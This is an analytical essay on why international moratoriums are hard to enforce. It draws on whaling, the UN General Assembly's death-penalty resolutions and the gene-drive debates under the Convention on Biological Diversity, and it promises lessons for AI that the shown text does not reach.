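# Why global moratoriums are hard to enforce: whaling, gene drives, the death penalty and what they imply for AI

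## What a moratorium is and how to judge whether it holds

A moratorium is a temporary suspension of a defined activity, lasting for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The word goes back to Roman law, where an imperial edict could defer a payment, and has since been applied to weapons tests, mining, laboratory experiments and whaling. Governments have used moratoriums between states since at least the 1950s, with very uneven results, and some people now want one on the development of advanced AI. No authority above states can enforce such a moratorium, so whether it holds depends largely on who has agreed to it, on what terms, and what happens to those who continue the activity.

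Scholars have written little about moratoriums in general. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases. The two UCLA law scholars compared twelve moratoriums, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, to learn what a moratorium could do for climate engineering (deliberate intervention in the global climate, for example by spraying reflective droplets into the upper atmosphere). They included only moratoriums that had taken effect, formally or in practice. That makes sense for studying how moratoriums work, but it means their cases can't show how often a call for a moratorium fails to produce one.

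### Scope, actors and ending condition

Under the definition Herzog and Parson use, a moratorium has three basic parts: its scope (the activities it covers), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and its ending condition (the date, finding or vote meant to end it).

Scope can be the hardest part of a moratorium to settle. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering. All of them covered large-scale use. The strictest also covered the smallest outdoor experiments, and a few were vague enough to cover computer modelling. Some allowed or suspended research according to its purpose, which an outsider can rarely check. Size is easier to check, but somebody has to choose the limit, and any limit will look arbitrary when a harmless experiment differs from a dangerous one only in degree. Parson and David Keith had earlier suggested setting two limits.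 Everything above the higher limit would stop, research below the lower one could go ahead, and anything in between would wait until people knew more.

A group may impose a moratorium on itself, as when researchers agree to pause their own work. Such a group can often apply only moral pressure to a member who breaks the agreement. An outside authority, such as a government that funds the research, can also withhold money or pass a law.

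An ending condition can be a date, an event, a vote, or a combination of these. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty combined a date with a procedure in 1991, when they suspended mining on the continent for fifty years. After that they may hold a review conference, where a majority can adopt rules for mining. At the urging of the United States, they added a walk-out clause: if an amendment to allow mining fails to take effect within three years, any party may leave the agreement and start mining two years later. Environmental groups had wanted a permanent ban but still counted the result as a victory, because the burden now falls on those who want to mine.

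A ban has no such end built in, while regulation lets the activity go on within limits. Under a single whaling treaty, catch quotas above zero were regulation, and the 1982 decision to set commercial quotas at zero, pending a scientific review, was a moratorium. In practice the categories overlap. ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that opposes climate engineering, has used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably, and a moratorium whose ending condition nobody can meet is in effect a ban.

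### What a moratorium is for

Herzog and Parson sort moratoriums by purpose:

- A risk-management moratorium buys time to study and control a danger that people understand poorly.
- A principled-conflict moratorium marks a partial victory for people who think the activity wrong whatever its consequences.
- A bargaining moratorium stops the parties to a negotiation from grabbing an advantage while they talk.

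Some bargaining moratoriums have succeeded. In the 1990s Mexico feared that American companies would drain oil and gas reservoirs under the Gulf of Mexico from the American side of the border. In a 2000 treaty, both countries agreed not to drill within 1.4 nautical miles of their new boundary for ten years, and they later extended the term to 2014. They used the time to negotiate rules for developing the shared reservoirs, then lifted the moratorium. Both governments knew what they wanted and stood to gain from a deal, which is true in few of the harder cases.

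A risk-management moratorium is supposed to end when people know enough about the danger, so it has to allow the research that would produce that knowledge. This was fairly easy when the danger was a leak from a laboratory, because researchers could study containment without running the risky experiments. It is much harder for climate engineering, because some of the risks would only show up in field trials.

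Real cases often mix the types, and the stated purpose may not be the one that counts. *Moratoria in international politics* (2011), by Sarah Lieberman, Tim Gray and A. J. R. Groom, compared the whaling moratorium with the European Union's suspension of approvals for genetically modified products from 1999. Formally, both put off a decision until scientists had done more work. In practice, the three concluded, the European suspension let political tempers cool, and the whaling moratorium was a moral denunciation of killing whales. (The EU's official position is that it never had a moratorium at all.)

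Herzog and Parson have a plausible explanation for the mismatch. People who object on principle would prefer a ban but usually lack the votes for one, so they recruit allies who worry about risk, and the coalition writes the text in terms of risk. If enough members object on moral grounds, a later scientific report, however reassuring, will not change their minds, and the states that accepted the suspension as a pause will feel cheated.

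### The legal forms

The moratoriums compared here take four legal forms. They differ a good deal in how an unwilling state gets out.

One form of moratorium is a decision made under a treaty that gives members a right to object. The whaling convention of 1946 created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A change binds every member except those that formally object within ninety days. An objecting state remains a voting member of the commission and can legally ignore the new limit.

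Members of some other treaties decide by consensus. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on the conservation and use of living nature, any member can block a decision. An unwilling state therefore gets its way before the decision, by negotiating a weaker text, instead of afterwards. Consensus doesn't make the text law, either. In 2010 the convention's members adopted a decision on climate engineering that Herzog and Parson count among their eighteen moratorium proposals and describe as nonbinding.

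The United Nations General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, even if the states it addresses object. But a resolution that calls on states to suspend something isn't legally binding, so a state that loses the vote doesn't need to opt out of it.

A state or a group of researchers can also simply declare a voluntary pause. Simon Cleobury, head of arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, assessed such pauses in a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He writes that a pause binds the declaring state politically but not legally, though he thinks most states treat the two as having the same effect. International law does recognise a one-sided promise as binding, but only if the state intended it to be. The state can revoke the pause at any time. The pause binds nobody else, and it is unlikely to come with verification, the means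 by which others check compliance.

Cleobury still sees value in pauses, because years of restraint can create a norm that a government suffers politically for breaking. His own examples give this mixed support. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all declared that they no longer produce fissile material, the core explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons. These declarations are hard for outsiders to confirm and have not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate a treaty on the subject. He also uses the word "moratorium" too broadly when he applies it to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since the promise suspends nothing that China was doing and has no ending condition.

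### Enforcement authority

A rule can be legally binding even if nobody has the authority to enforce it. That authority consists of four powers: to bind a party to the rule, to detect that it is continuing the activity, to judge that this breaks the rule, and to penalize it. Detecting and judging are easy to confuse. Anyone watching a harbour can see a ship unload a whale, but someone with the authority to decide must judge whether the crew killed it for sale or for scientific research, which the whaling convention allows.

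Within one country, a single body may hold all four powers. In 2014 the US government suspended funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. A funding agency can write a moratorium into the terms of a grant, ask for reports, decide that a laboratory has broken the terms and stop the money, but it has these powers only over those it funds.

Between states, the four powers are usually scattered, and some may be missing. *Can Legalization Last?*, an article on the whaling regime, applies a framework from international relations that scores a regime on three qualities: how far its rules are legal obligations, how precise they are, and how much authority states have given to a neutral decision-maker. The whaling regime scores high on obligation and precision but low on delegated authority. According to the article, this combination is widespread, and most analyses overlook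 it. When a proposed treaty is described as "binding", that word covers only one of the four powers.

*Resurrecting the International Whaling Commission* links the commission's design to a traditional theory that states comply with rules because they recognise their own interest in them. That was a reasonable assumption while all the members wanted whales left to hunt. In the late 1970s the commission's agenda moved from managing the hunt towards ending it, and the whaling states began looking for ways around the rules. The commission had few means of its own to stop them, so any serious penalty would have to come from national governments.

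### Three measures of success

People who call a moratorium a success may mean that the rule is still formally in force, that the parties comply with it, or that there is less of the activity than there would have been without the rule. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The international regulation of whaling could be judged a success by its effect on whales or a failure by the state of the IWC. *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) calls it a tremendous success that cut the hunt dramatically from its 1960s peak and brought almost every species out of danger of extinction. Yet the same essay describes the IWC as being in such a crisis that it might not survive.

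States can comply fully with a rule that achieves almost nothing. Through the 1960s the commission ignored its own scientists and set catch limits higher than whale stocks could bear, so a fleet could obey every rule and still help deplete them. Members also broke the rules. The historian Kurk Dorsey points out in *Cheaters Sometimes Prosper* (2010) that the commission struggled with violations for its first twenty-five years, which complicates legal scholars' use of whaling as a textbook example of full compliance while the whales disappeared. Compliance also can't be used to judge a state that has lodged an objection or received only a recommendation, because that state has no binding rule to break.

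Most people ultimately care about the fall in the activity, which is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires a comparison with an unobservable world in which nobody adopted the rule. A drop after the decision is weak evidence by itself. Herzog and Parson note that demand for whale products was already declining before 1982, so some of the fall in catches would probably have happened anyway. Conversely, a moratorium that some states openly flout may still have kept others from starting.

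### Three cases and the questions to ask of them

Since 2007 the UN General Assembly has repeatedly called on states to suspend executions. Because states themselves carry out executions, each government would have to enforce the suspension against itself.

A gene drive is a genetic element, natural or engineered, that passes to more than the usual half of offspring and so can spread through a wild population. Campaigners have asked the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on engineered gene drives.

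In 1982 the IWC voted to set commercial catch limits at zero starting in 1986, against the wishes of states that still had whaling fleets. Some of those states formally objected, and some kept whaling under exemptions.

Of the three cases, only gene drives are a new technology, but whaling and the death penalty are still informative. They expose obstacles such as governments that will not consent, rights to opt out, and a shortage of anyone willing to punish violations. These obstacles come from the way states make rules for one another, so they would also apply to a new technology. Both cases also have decades of record behind them, which no new technology can have.

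The differences between these cases limit how far lessons from one apply to another. An old activity such as whaling has ships, jobs and habits built around it that a moratorium has to overcome, while a new activity has fewer established interests to defend it. But Herzog and Parson suspect that moratoriums on new activities may be less stable, because technical progress keeps changing what the activity is and what people object to. They left the death penalty out of their twelve cases because a worldwide moratorium on it was only a proposal. The death penalty is still useful for judging enforcement because it shows what a call for suspension can do without a legal duty.

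Once the scope and the ending condition of a moratorium are clear, these are the questions to put to it, in this order:

1. Does it bind anyone, and in particular the actors who are able and inclined to carry on?
2. Can those actors agree on it before the activity has spread too far to stop?
3. What exemptions and exits does it leave them?
4. Who can detect a breach, and who has the standing to call it one?
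5. Who can make a breach costly, and would they accept the cost to themselves of doing so?
6. Has the activity fallen below the level that it would have reached without the moratorium?

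## Whether anyone is bound: the UN resolutions on the death penalty

Between 2007 and 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted ten resolutions that call on every state to stop executing people. About two-thirds of the UN's members now vote for them, but the resolutions are not binding on any state.

### What the resolution asks for

The resolutions mainly ask states to "establish a moratorium on executions, with a view to abolishing the death penalty", and their sponsors have added many other requests over the years. According to Business Standard's *India votes against UNGA resolution seeking moratorium on death penalty* (2026), the draft that Mexico introduced in November 2026 also asks states that have abolished the penalty not to bring it back. It asks states that keep the penalty to apply it to fewer offences, drop mandatory death sentences and spare anyone who was under eighteen at the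 time of the crime.

The moratorium covers only executions, so courts can go on passing death sentences. Unusually, it is supposed to end in abolition, with no point at which executions could properly resume. In Herzog and Parson's scheme, that makes it a principled-conflict moratorium. The sponsors want executions to stop for good, but a suspension is a smaller request to make of a state that isn't ready to abolish the death penalty. Opponents can see that the suspension is meant to lead to abolition.

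On the death penalty, the UN Charter allows the General Assembly only to make recommendations. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding 1966 treaty, permits the death penalty within limits. The Tribune's *"Travesty to term" capital punishment "state-inflicted death"* reports that both India and the United States relied on that article in November 2026. Even a state that votes for the resolution can keep executing people without breaking a rule. When Italy's delegate introduced the 2024 draft, he said it required no change to any state's constitution or laws.

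A non-binding resolution can still have consequences if someone penalizes countries that ignore it, as trade measures did for the General Assembly's resolution against large driftnets. No such measures back the resolutions on executions.

### The sovereignty amendment

The Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social, humanitarian and cultural affairs and includes every member state, votes on the draft first. In 2018 Singapore, acting for 34 countries, proposed adding a sentence to reaffirm "the sovereign right of all countries to develop their own legal systems", including the right to choose penalties, subject to their obligations under international law. The committee accepted the amendment by 96 votes to 73, with 14 abstentions, according to the United Nations press release on the meeting.

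The sponsors repeatedly omit the sentence on the right to choose penalties from their drafts, and opponents keep restoring it by vote. In 2022 the vote was 103 to 68, according to the United Nations' *Missing Persons, Extrajudicial Executions, Death Penalty Moratorium among Rights Questions*, and Singapore's delegate pointed out that committee majorities had already adopted the language three times. In 2024 it was 105 to 65, according to the United Nations' *Texts on Trafficking in Women and Girls, Death Penalty Moratorium*. That year the amendment placed the sentence ahead of the first operative paragraph, so it came before any of the requests. The text the committee approved in November 2026 also contains the sentence.

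The sentence reaffirming a state's power to choose its penalties has almost no legal effect, because a recommendation can't take that power away. In 2018 Canada's delegate called the amendment unnecessary because the sponsors had already included sovereignty in their text. Yet the sponsors have fought it hard. C-Fam, a conservative advocacy group, quotes Singapore's ambassador complaining that they had mobilised their diplomats around the world "to defeat one single sentence".

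Their reason, as some delegates put it in 2024, is that the sentence lets a state treat the whole call as null and void. They have a point. The resolution has no legal force, so it can exert only moral pressure, and a government criticized for its executions can respond by quoting one paragraph of the resolution against the next.

Many states vote for both the moratorium resolution and the amendment. In the committee in 2024, 131 of the UN's 193 members backed the resolution and 62 did not. Even if all 62 had voted for the amendment, at least 43 of its 105 supporters must also have voted for the moratorium. The same calculation gives at least 26 such states in 2018 and 36 in 2022. These governments vote for the moratorium with a written assurance that they may go on as before. Some of them might well have abstained without it, in which case part of the growth in support reflects how little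 the resolution requires of its supporters.

### How support has grown

The Assembly votes on the text twice, first in the Third Committee in November and then in a plenary session of the full Assembly, usually in December. The same states may vote both times, but the totals differ because delegations miss a vote or change their position. For example, the Community of Sant'Egidio's *First UN vote for a moratorium on the death penalty* (2024) lists Zimbabwe among the first-time supporters in the November 2024 committee vote. Amnesty International, the human-rights organisation, did not include Zimbabwe in its list of new supporters after the plenary vote a month later.

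| Year | Third Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 99, 52, 33 | 104 |
| 2018 | 123, 36, 30 | 121 |
| 2022 | 126, 37, 24 | 125 |
| 2024 | 131, 36, 21 | 130 |
| 2026 | 133, 33, 16 | due in December |

Press reports and campaigners often mix up the committee and plenary votes. Business Standard reported that the 193-member Assembly adopted the resolution on 13 November 2026, but it was the committee that did so. Infobae's *México respalda en la ONU la moratoria global* (2026) correctly attributes the vote to the committee and adds that the plenary would make the final decision in December. The Community of Sant'Egidio compared the committee's 131 votes in 2024 with the plenary's 104 in 2007. Between those years, support rose by 26 votes in the plenary and by 32 in the committee. Support in the committee fell to 120 votes in 2020, as the International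 Commission against the Death Penalty (2020) reported, before recovering.

The latest gains look smaller in Amnesty International's (2024) state-by-state account of the 2024 plenary vote. Yes votes rose by five from 2022, as nine states joined the yes side and four left it. Four of the nine (Sao Tome and Principe, Seychelles, Somalia and Vanuatu) had not voted in 2022. The other five (Antigua and Barbuda, Gabon, Kenya, Morocco and Zambia) had abstained or voted no. Of the four that left, Guinea and Uganda abstained, while the Central African Republic and the Marshall Islands were absent. The no side also shrank by five, but three of its former members (Dominica, Grenada and Syria) were absent.

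Something similar may have happened in committee in 2026. Votes against and abstentions fell by a combined eight, but votes for the resolution rose by only two, and the number of states that did not vote rose from five to eleven.

A state's vote is also a poor guide to its practice. Somalia voted for the moratorium in December 2024, but it is one of the ten countries that Amnesty knows to have executed people in each of the last five years. Papua New Guinea abolished the death penalty in 2022 and then switched from abstaining to voting against the resolution.

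### Executions since 2024

Amnesty is also the main source for the number of executions. It campaigns for abolition everywhere, so its commentary needs some care, but its totals are minimums compiled from official figures, court judgments, press reports and prisoners' families. Amnesty International's *Asia-Pacific continues to dominate global executions tally* reports 2,707 recorded executions in 17 countries in 2025, the most since 1981 and 78% more than in 2024.

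That looks like a worldwide surge until Iran is set apart.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 972 | 2,159 | +1,187 (122%) |
| All other countries | 546 | 548 | +2 (0.4%) |
| Recorded total | 1,518 | 2,707 | +1,189 (78%) |

Iran accounts for all but two of the additional executions. The 2024 figure of 972 is a minimum, so better counting could explain some of the increase, but the 2024 count would have to have been very poor for this to explain much of it. The Iranian government's reasons seem to be domestic. Arab News' *'Staggering' Iran toll drives up global executions* (2026) notes that rights groups saw executions increase again in 2026, after protests in January and the war against Israel and the United States.

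One state accounts for the recorded rise in executions. The total for all other countries was flat, but the figures for several of them changed considerably. Executions rose from 25 to 47 in the United States, from 13 to 23 in Egypt, from 6 to 17 in Kuwait and from 9 to 17 in Singapore, according to Amnesty International (2026). Saudi Arabia executed at least 356 people, exceeding the record it had set the year before. Japan, South Sudan, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates resumed executions after a break. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* also reports large falls in Iraq and Somalia, which roughly cancelled these increases.

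None of these totals includes China. Amnesty believes that China executes thousands of people a year, more than any other country, but the government classifies the number as a state secret. The total also leaves out a significant number of suspected executions in North Korea and Viet Nam. A fall of 1,200 in China's executions in 2025 would have cancelled out the recorded worldwide increase, while a rise would have made the true increase larger. Whether the world is executing more people or fewer is the most basic fact about compliance, but it can't be established without China's figure, which the resolution gives nobody the power to demand.

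The states that execute people overwhelmingly vote no. Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Egypt, Kuwait and Singapore all opposed the resolution in November 2026, and together they carried out 2,619 of the 2,707 executions that Amnesty recorded for 2025, or about 97%. China also voted no. The majority in favour has grown for nearly twenty years, but mostly by adding states that were not executing anyone.

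### Whether the resolution works by example

Supporters can reply that nobody expected Iran to obey, and that the resolution works slowly, by making executions embarrassing and giving reformers something to cite at home. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, argues that adopting the resolution builds support for abolition and advances national debates. Amnesty credits the resolutions with keeping the death penalty under scrutiny. This account could also help explain why the number of countries that have abolished the death penalty for all crimes rose from 90 in 2007 to 113 in 2024. The number that carry out executions has stayed at twenty or fewer since 2018, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

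Abolition was spreading faster before the first resolution, however. When Amnesty began its campaign in 1977, 16 countries had abolished the death penalty completely. Thirty years later 90 had, an average gain of about 2.5 a year. From 2007 to 2024 the average was about 1.4, and at the end of 2025 the total was still 113. The resolutions need not have caused the slowdown, since the earlier period includes the end of communist rule in eastern Europe, and the countries that found abolition easy presumably went first. But the trend can't count as evidence that the resolutions worked, because it was well under way when they began in 2007.

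The order of events within individual countries supports the same conclusion. Zambia abolished the death penalty in December 2022 and first voted for the moratorium in 2024. Amnesty itself describes the new votes of 2024 as "reflecting steady advances and dialogues towards abolition at national level". If that is right, the votes followed domestic change rather than causing it. Kenya and Morocco would be better tests, because both first voted yes in 2024 with the death penalty still in their law, though neither has executed anyone since the early 1990s. If they abolish it and their legislators cite the UN vote, that would be some direct evidence for the supporters' account.

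Even then it would be hard to say how much the resolution had contributed. Every UN member hears the same call at the same time, so there are no similar states that didn't hear it to compare them with. Reformers in those countries also draw on churches, courts, neighbouring states and Amnesty itself. The resolution may have helped, particularly in states that had already stopped executing people and needed a reason to change the law, but the vote totals and execution counts don't establish that it did.

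The example of other countries has had little visible effect on the states that still execute people. India told the Third Committee in November 2026 that there is "no international consensus against capital punishment". The American delegate said the United States was disengaging from most of the committee's resolutions. Shame works on governments that mind being in a minority, but these governments are not alone, and they can cite a sentence about sovereign rights that more than a hundred states have endorsed.

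### Where refusing had a price

Some states have bound themselves by treaty, which matters when a government wants to bring executions back. The UN General Assembly asks abolitionist states not to do so, while Article 4(3) of the American Convention on Human Rights forbids parties that have abolished the death penalty from restoring it. A protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also commits its parties to abolition. Kyrgyzstan joined that protocol in 2010, and its Constitutional Court has since ruled attempts to restore the death penalty unconstitutional. Despite ten General Assembly resolutions, Burkina Faso's government has adopted a draft bill to reinstate the penalty for treason, terrorism and espionage.

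A treaty binds only the states that join it, though, so a government that wants to execute people can stay out. European institutions responded by offering such governments membership in return for giving up the death penalty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention's Protocol No. 6 of 1983 abolishes the death penalty in peacetime, and Protocol No. 13 of 2002 abolishes it in wartime as well. From the mid-1990s the Council expected states that wanted to join to suspend executions immediately and commit to ratifying Protocol No. 6. The European Union also requires abolition for membership. Turkey abolished the death penalty for peacetime crimes in 2002, while it was trying to open EU accession talks.

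Ukraine's record suggests that the threat of exclusion mattered more than its promise to stop executions. It made that promise when it joined the Council of Europe in 1995, but continued executing people into 1997. The Council's parliamentary assembly threatened to exclude the Ukrainian delegation. Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty at the end of 1999, and parliament removed it from the criminal code the following year. The UN can't apply the same pressure, because the states that execute people are already members and the General Assembly has no power to make their membership depend on stopping.

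The European method has an obvious limit, which is that it works only on states that want to be let in. Belarus never joined the Council and went on using the death penalty long after its neighbours had stopped. (2025 was the first year since 1994 with no recorded execution or new death sentence there, according to Ta Nea's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek newspaper report.)

Russia has not resumed executions since it lost its membership of the Council of Europe. It joined in February 1996, promising to suspend executions immediately and to ratify Protocol No. 6 within three years. It carried out its last execution later that year, signed the protocol in 1997 and never ratified it. Since then the suspension has rested largely on Russia's Constitutional Court. In 1999 the court barred death sentences until jury trials were available in every region of the country. In 2009, when that condition was about to be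 met, it kept the ban, partly because Russia had signed the protocol and partly because the country had gone so long without executions. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2026 Russia voted for the UN moratorium.

So a condition of membership can start a suspension of executions that domestic institutions then continue after the membership ends. It is harder to say how firmly those institutions will hold. Russia has been outside the Council of Europe for only a few years, and its government has enough control over the courts that it could probably get a different ruling if it wanted one. A suspension can also last in a country that never belonged to the Council, as it has in Tajikistan.

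Still, a court ruling makes executions harder to resume. Pakistan suspended executions in 2008 without a treaty or court ruling that required it to, and carried out only one between 2009 and 2013. In December 2014 gunmen killed 149 people, most of them children, at a school in Peshawar. The government lifted the suspension, and Pakistan executed 326 people in 2015, according to The Express Tribune's *At UNGA, Pakistan opposes ban on death penalty* (2022). In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside Moscow, and prominent politicians called for the death penalty to return. Russia's 2009 court ruling barred this, and the government left the ruling in place.

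## Whether it can be agreed in time: the calls for a moratorium on gene drives

Unlike executions, which a government can stop at any time, a gene drive may keep spreading through a wild population long after the people who released it have changed their minds. A moratorium on releases therefore has to take effect before the first successful one. Campaigners have been asking the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity for such a moratorium since 2016, but the members have so far agreed only to a list of precautions.

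### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A mosquito with one modified copy therefore passes it to about half of its offspring. A modification that neither helps nor harms the insect stays about as rare as it was at release, while a harmful one becomes rarer.

The best-known kind of engineered drive raises these odds by copying itself. Its designers give a chromosome the instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In the cells that make eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot. The cell then repairs the break using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive across. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

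Suppose a released gene drive makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population. Assume the insects mate at random, the drive always copies itself successfully and it doesn't harm its carriers. A mosquito with even one copy of the drive then passes it to all its young, so only mosquitoes with two ordinary copies can pass on the ordinary version. If the ordinary version's share is *p* in one generation, it is *p*² in the next. That share starts at 0.99 and falls slowly at first, then very fast.

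| Generation | Share of an ordinary modified gene | Share of a gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Malaria mosquitoes can get through ten generations in a year.

A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. Under the same assumptions about mating and copying, a rare drive becomes more common as long as a carrier leaves more than half as many offspring as an ordinary mosquito, because copying doubles the share of those offspring that inherit the drive. Designers can therefore try to shrink or eliminate a population by spreading infertility. They can also try to change the population, for example by making mosquitoes resistant to the malaria parasite.

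Real drives perform worse than the table shows. Cells sometimes repair the cut without copying the drive, leaving a sequence that CRISPR no longer recognises. If the drive is harmful, natural selection favours mosquitoes with that resistant sequence. Researchers have avoided this in the laboratory by targeting genes that tolerate very little change. In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London reported a drive that made females with two copies sterile and wiped out two caged populations of a malaria mosquito within about a dozen generations. Results in cages may not hold for wild populations across a continent, and nobody is publicly known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

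If someone releases a gene drive, neighbouring countries may get it too, even if they have refused it. The wind carries some mosquitoes much further than they could fly unaided. The Cartagena Protocol, a supplementary agreement on genetically modified organisms under the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires an exporter to get a country's consent before first shipping it a living modified organism for release. That rule covers only deliberate shipments. When an organism may cross the border by itself and do significant harm, the releasing state must notify and consult the affected states, but they cannot veto the release.

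### The attempts of 2016 and 2018

In December 2016, campaigners asked the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Cancún, Mexico, for a moratorium on gene drives. According to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*, they wanted to freeze field trials and some laboratory research. The governments refused, and in decision XIII/17 they only noted that an earlier request for precaution about synthetic biology (roughly, the engineering of organisms with newer genetic tools) could also apply to some organisms containing gene drives.

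ETC Group, which also campaigns against climate engineering, presented even this text as progress because it put governments on alert. According to its account, published by the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Brazil had opposed any mention of gene drives. The account comes from an opponent of those countries' position, but it is consistent with how little the final text contains.

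The campaigners tried again in November 2018, when the Convention's members met in Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt. *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, reports that they called for an immediate international halt to both releases and experiments. More than 100 researchers, Britain's Royal Society and the African Union replied that restrictive language would hinder valuable research. Biologists had themselves paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, but this time many of the scientists who knew the technology best opposed restrictions.

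The draft that governments brought to Egypt still contained a call to refrain from releases, including experimental ones, though it was in square brackets to mark disagreement. Legal Planet credits African states with getting moratorium-like language out of the final text. In 2018 some of the strongest opposition to a moratorium came from the continent where most malaria deaths occur, contrary to the usual picture of rich biotechnology exporters overruling poor countries.

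Paragraph 11 of decision 14/19 replaced the call to refrain. In it, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity call on all governments to apply a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment, even experimentally, only under three conditions. Scientists must have assessed the risks of the particular case. Measures to avoid or minimise harm must be in place, "as appropriate". Where appropriate, someone must also have sought or obtained the consent or involvement of the indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

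"Sought or obtained" is a weak standard, because a government that asks a community for consent, is refused and goes ahead anyway has arguably met it. The consent clause also applies only in accordance with national circumstances and legislation, which leaves each government to decide how much the clause requires. Elsewhere in the decision, the members note an expert group's conclusion that free, prior and informed consent "might be warranted".

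### Two readings of one decision

Both sides claimed the text as a victory. Jim Thomas of ETC Group conceded that it was not a formal moratorium but suggested that it came fairly close. He also claimed that it mentioned only the risks of gene drives, not the benefits, The Scientist reported. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, called the result extraordinary because governments had put conditions even on experiments. But a representative of La Via Campesina, an international peasants' movement, complained to the press that the UN should have adopted a clear moratorium, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018).

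Supporters of the technology read the same decision as permission. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), a coalition that promotes such research, describes it as "a cautious but supportive approach" to developing gene drives.

Neither reading quite matches the decision. Thomas was wrong about the benefits, because paragraph 13 includes a request for governments to share assessments of the potential benefits as well as the adverse impacts of synthetic biology, and it lists gene-drive organisms among the applications. But "supportive" is too strong. The paragraphs devoted to gene drives mention only uncertainty and potential harm, and the closest they come to encouragement is a statement that research and analysis are needed before anyone considers a release.

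A representative of Third World Network, a campaign group sceptical of biotechnology, told Intellectual Property Watch that the important part was a footnote. The footnote ties the words "precautionary approach" to earlier decisions, which lead back to the Convention's preamble and its article on assessing environmental impacts. The preamble does not require a halt. It states that where biodiversity faces a serious threat, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing measures against that threat. One government could cite this to justify banning gene drives, while another could carry out a risk assessment, add some safeguards and claim to have taken such measures.

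Decision 14/19 isn't a moratorium by the definition used for the other cases. It suspends nothing and has no ending condition, and its wording, "calls upon", creates no legal duty. A government that intends to do a risk assessment anyway, as most regulators would, gives up very little by agreeing to it.

GMWatch (2018) expected further delay from the guidance on risk assessment that governments had decided to look into, because it would take years to write. This was a reasonable guess, since an expert group under the Cartagena Protocol did the work and the protocol's members welcomed the result only in 2024, at a meeting in Cali, Colombia. But decision 14/19 did not oblige anyone to wait for the guidance. The members wrote only that specific guidance "may be useful", so a country could have approved a release in the meantime and still met every condition in paragraph 11.

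The finished guidance doesn't prevent releases either. In decision 11/7, adopted under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the protocol's members describe it as additional voluntary material to support case-by-case assessment. The text discusses the precautionary approach in its introduction, before a separate section on engineered gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports the research, praised the guidance as balanced in its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) and welcomed the provision for weighing benefits to human health against the risks. Campaigners had hoped the guidance would delay releases, but it may give regulators a recognised procedure for approving them.

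### What consensus does to a proposal

The Convention has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). Any of them can block a decision on substance, because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. The draft rules of procedure would allow a two-thirds majority vote as a last resort, but the parties have left that provision in brackets, meaning it is not agreed, since the 1990s.

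A news report carried by the pro-biotechnology Genetic Literacy Project concluded that a gene-drive moratorium was never likely to succeed against biotechnology-friendly countries for this reason, and that delegates settled on wording vague enough for both sides to accept. The report seems right about the outcome, but it wrongly describes the decision as a change to the treaty. A formal amendment would be easier to adopt, because the Convention allows a two-thirds vote if all efforts at consensus fail. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so the opponents could lose the vote, decline to ratify and carry on.

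A decision passes by consensus if nobody formally objects, and the chair has some discretion over what counts as a formal objection. In December 2022 the Chinese president of the Convention's meeting in Montreal declared its global biodiversity framework adopted minutes after the Congolese delegate had said that he could not support it. The Convention's lawyer held that the delegate's statement was not a formal objection. This approach might work for a non-binding framework that nearly every country wants, but it would be a poor way to impose a moratorium on the countries whose laboratories it was supposed to stop.

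More often, the contested words are dropped. At the Convention's October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, the Armenian presidency broke several deadlocks by offering compromise texts. *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis by the German green foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, reports that the final versions left out proposed passages on harmful subsidies and on reshaping the economic system, and that the president adopted these versions to applause when nobody objected. The call to refrain from gene-drive releases had also been dropped in 2018.

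Requiring consensus favours whatever happens if there is no agreement. Without a decision, gene-drive work remains legal wherever national law allows it, so those who want to continue can block a moratorium by withholding their consent. If the Convention had started from a rule that nobody may release a gene drive without all the neighbours' approval, the same requirement would protect the opponents instead.

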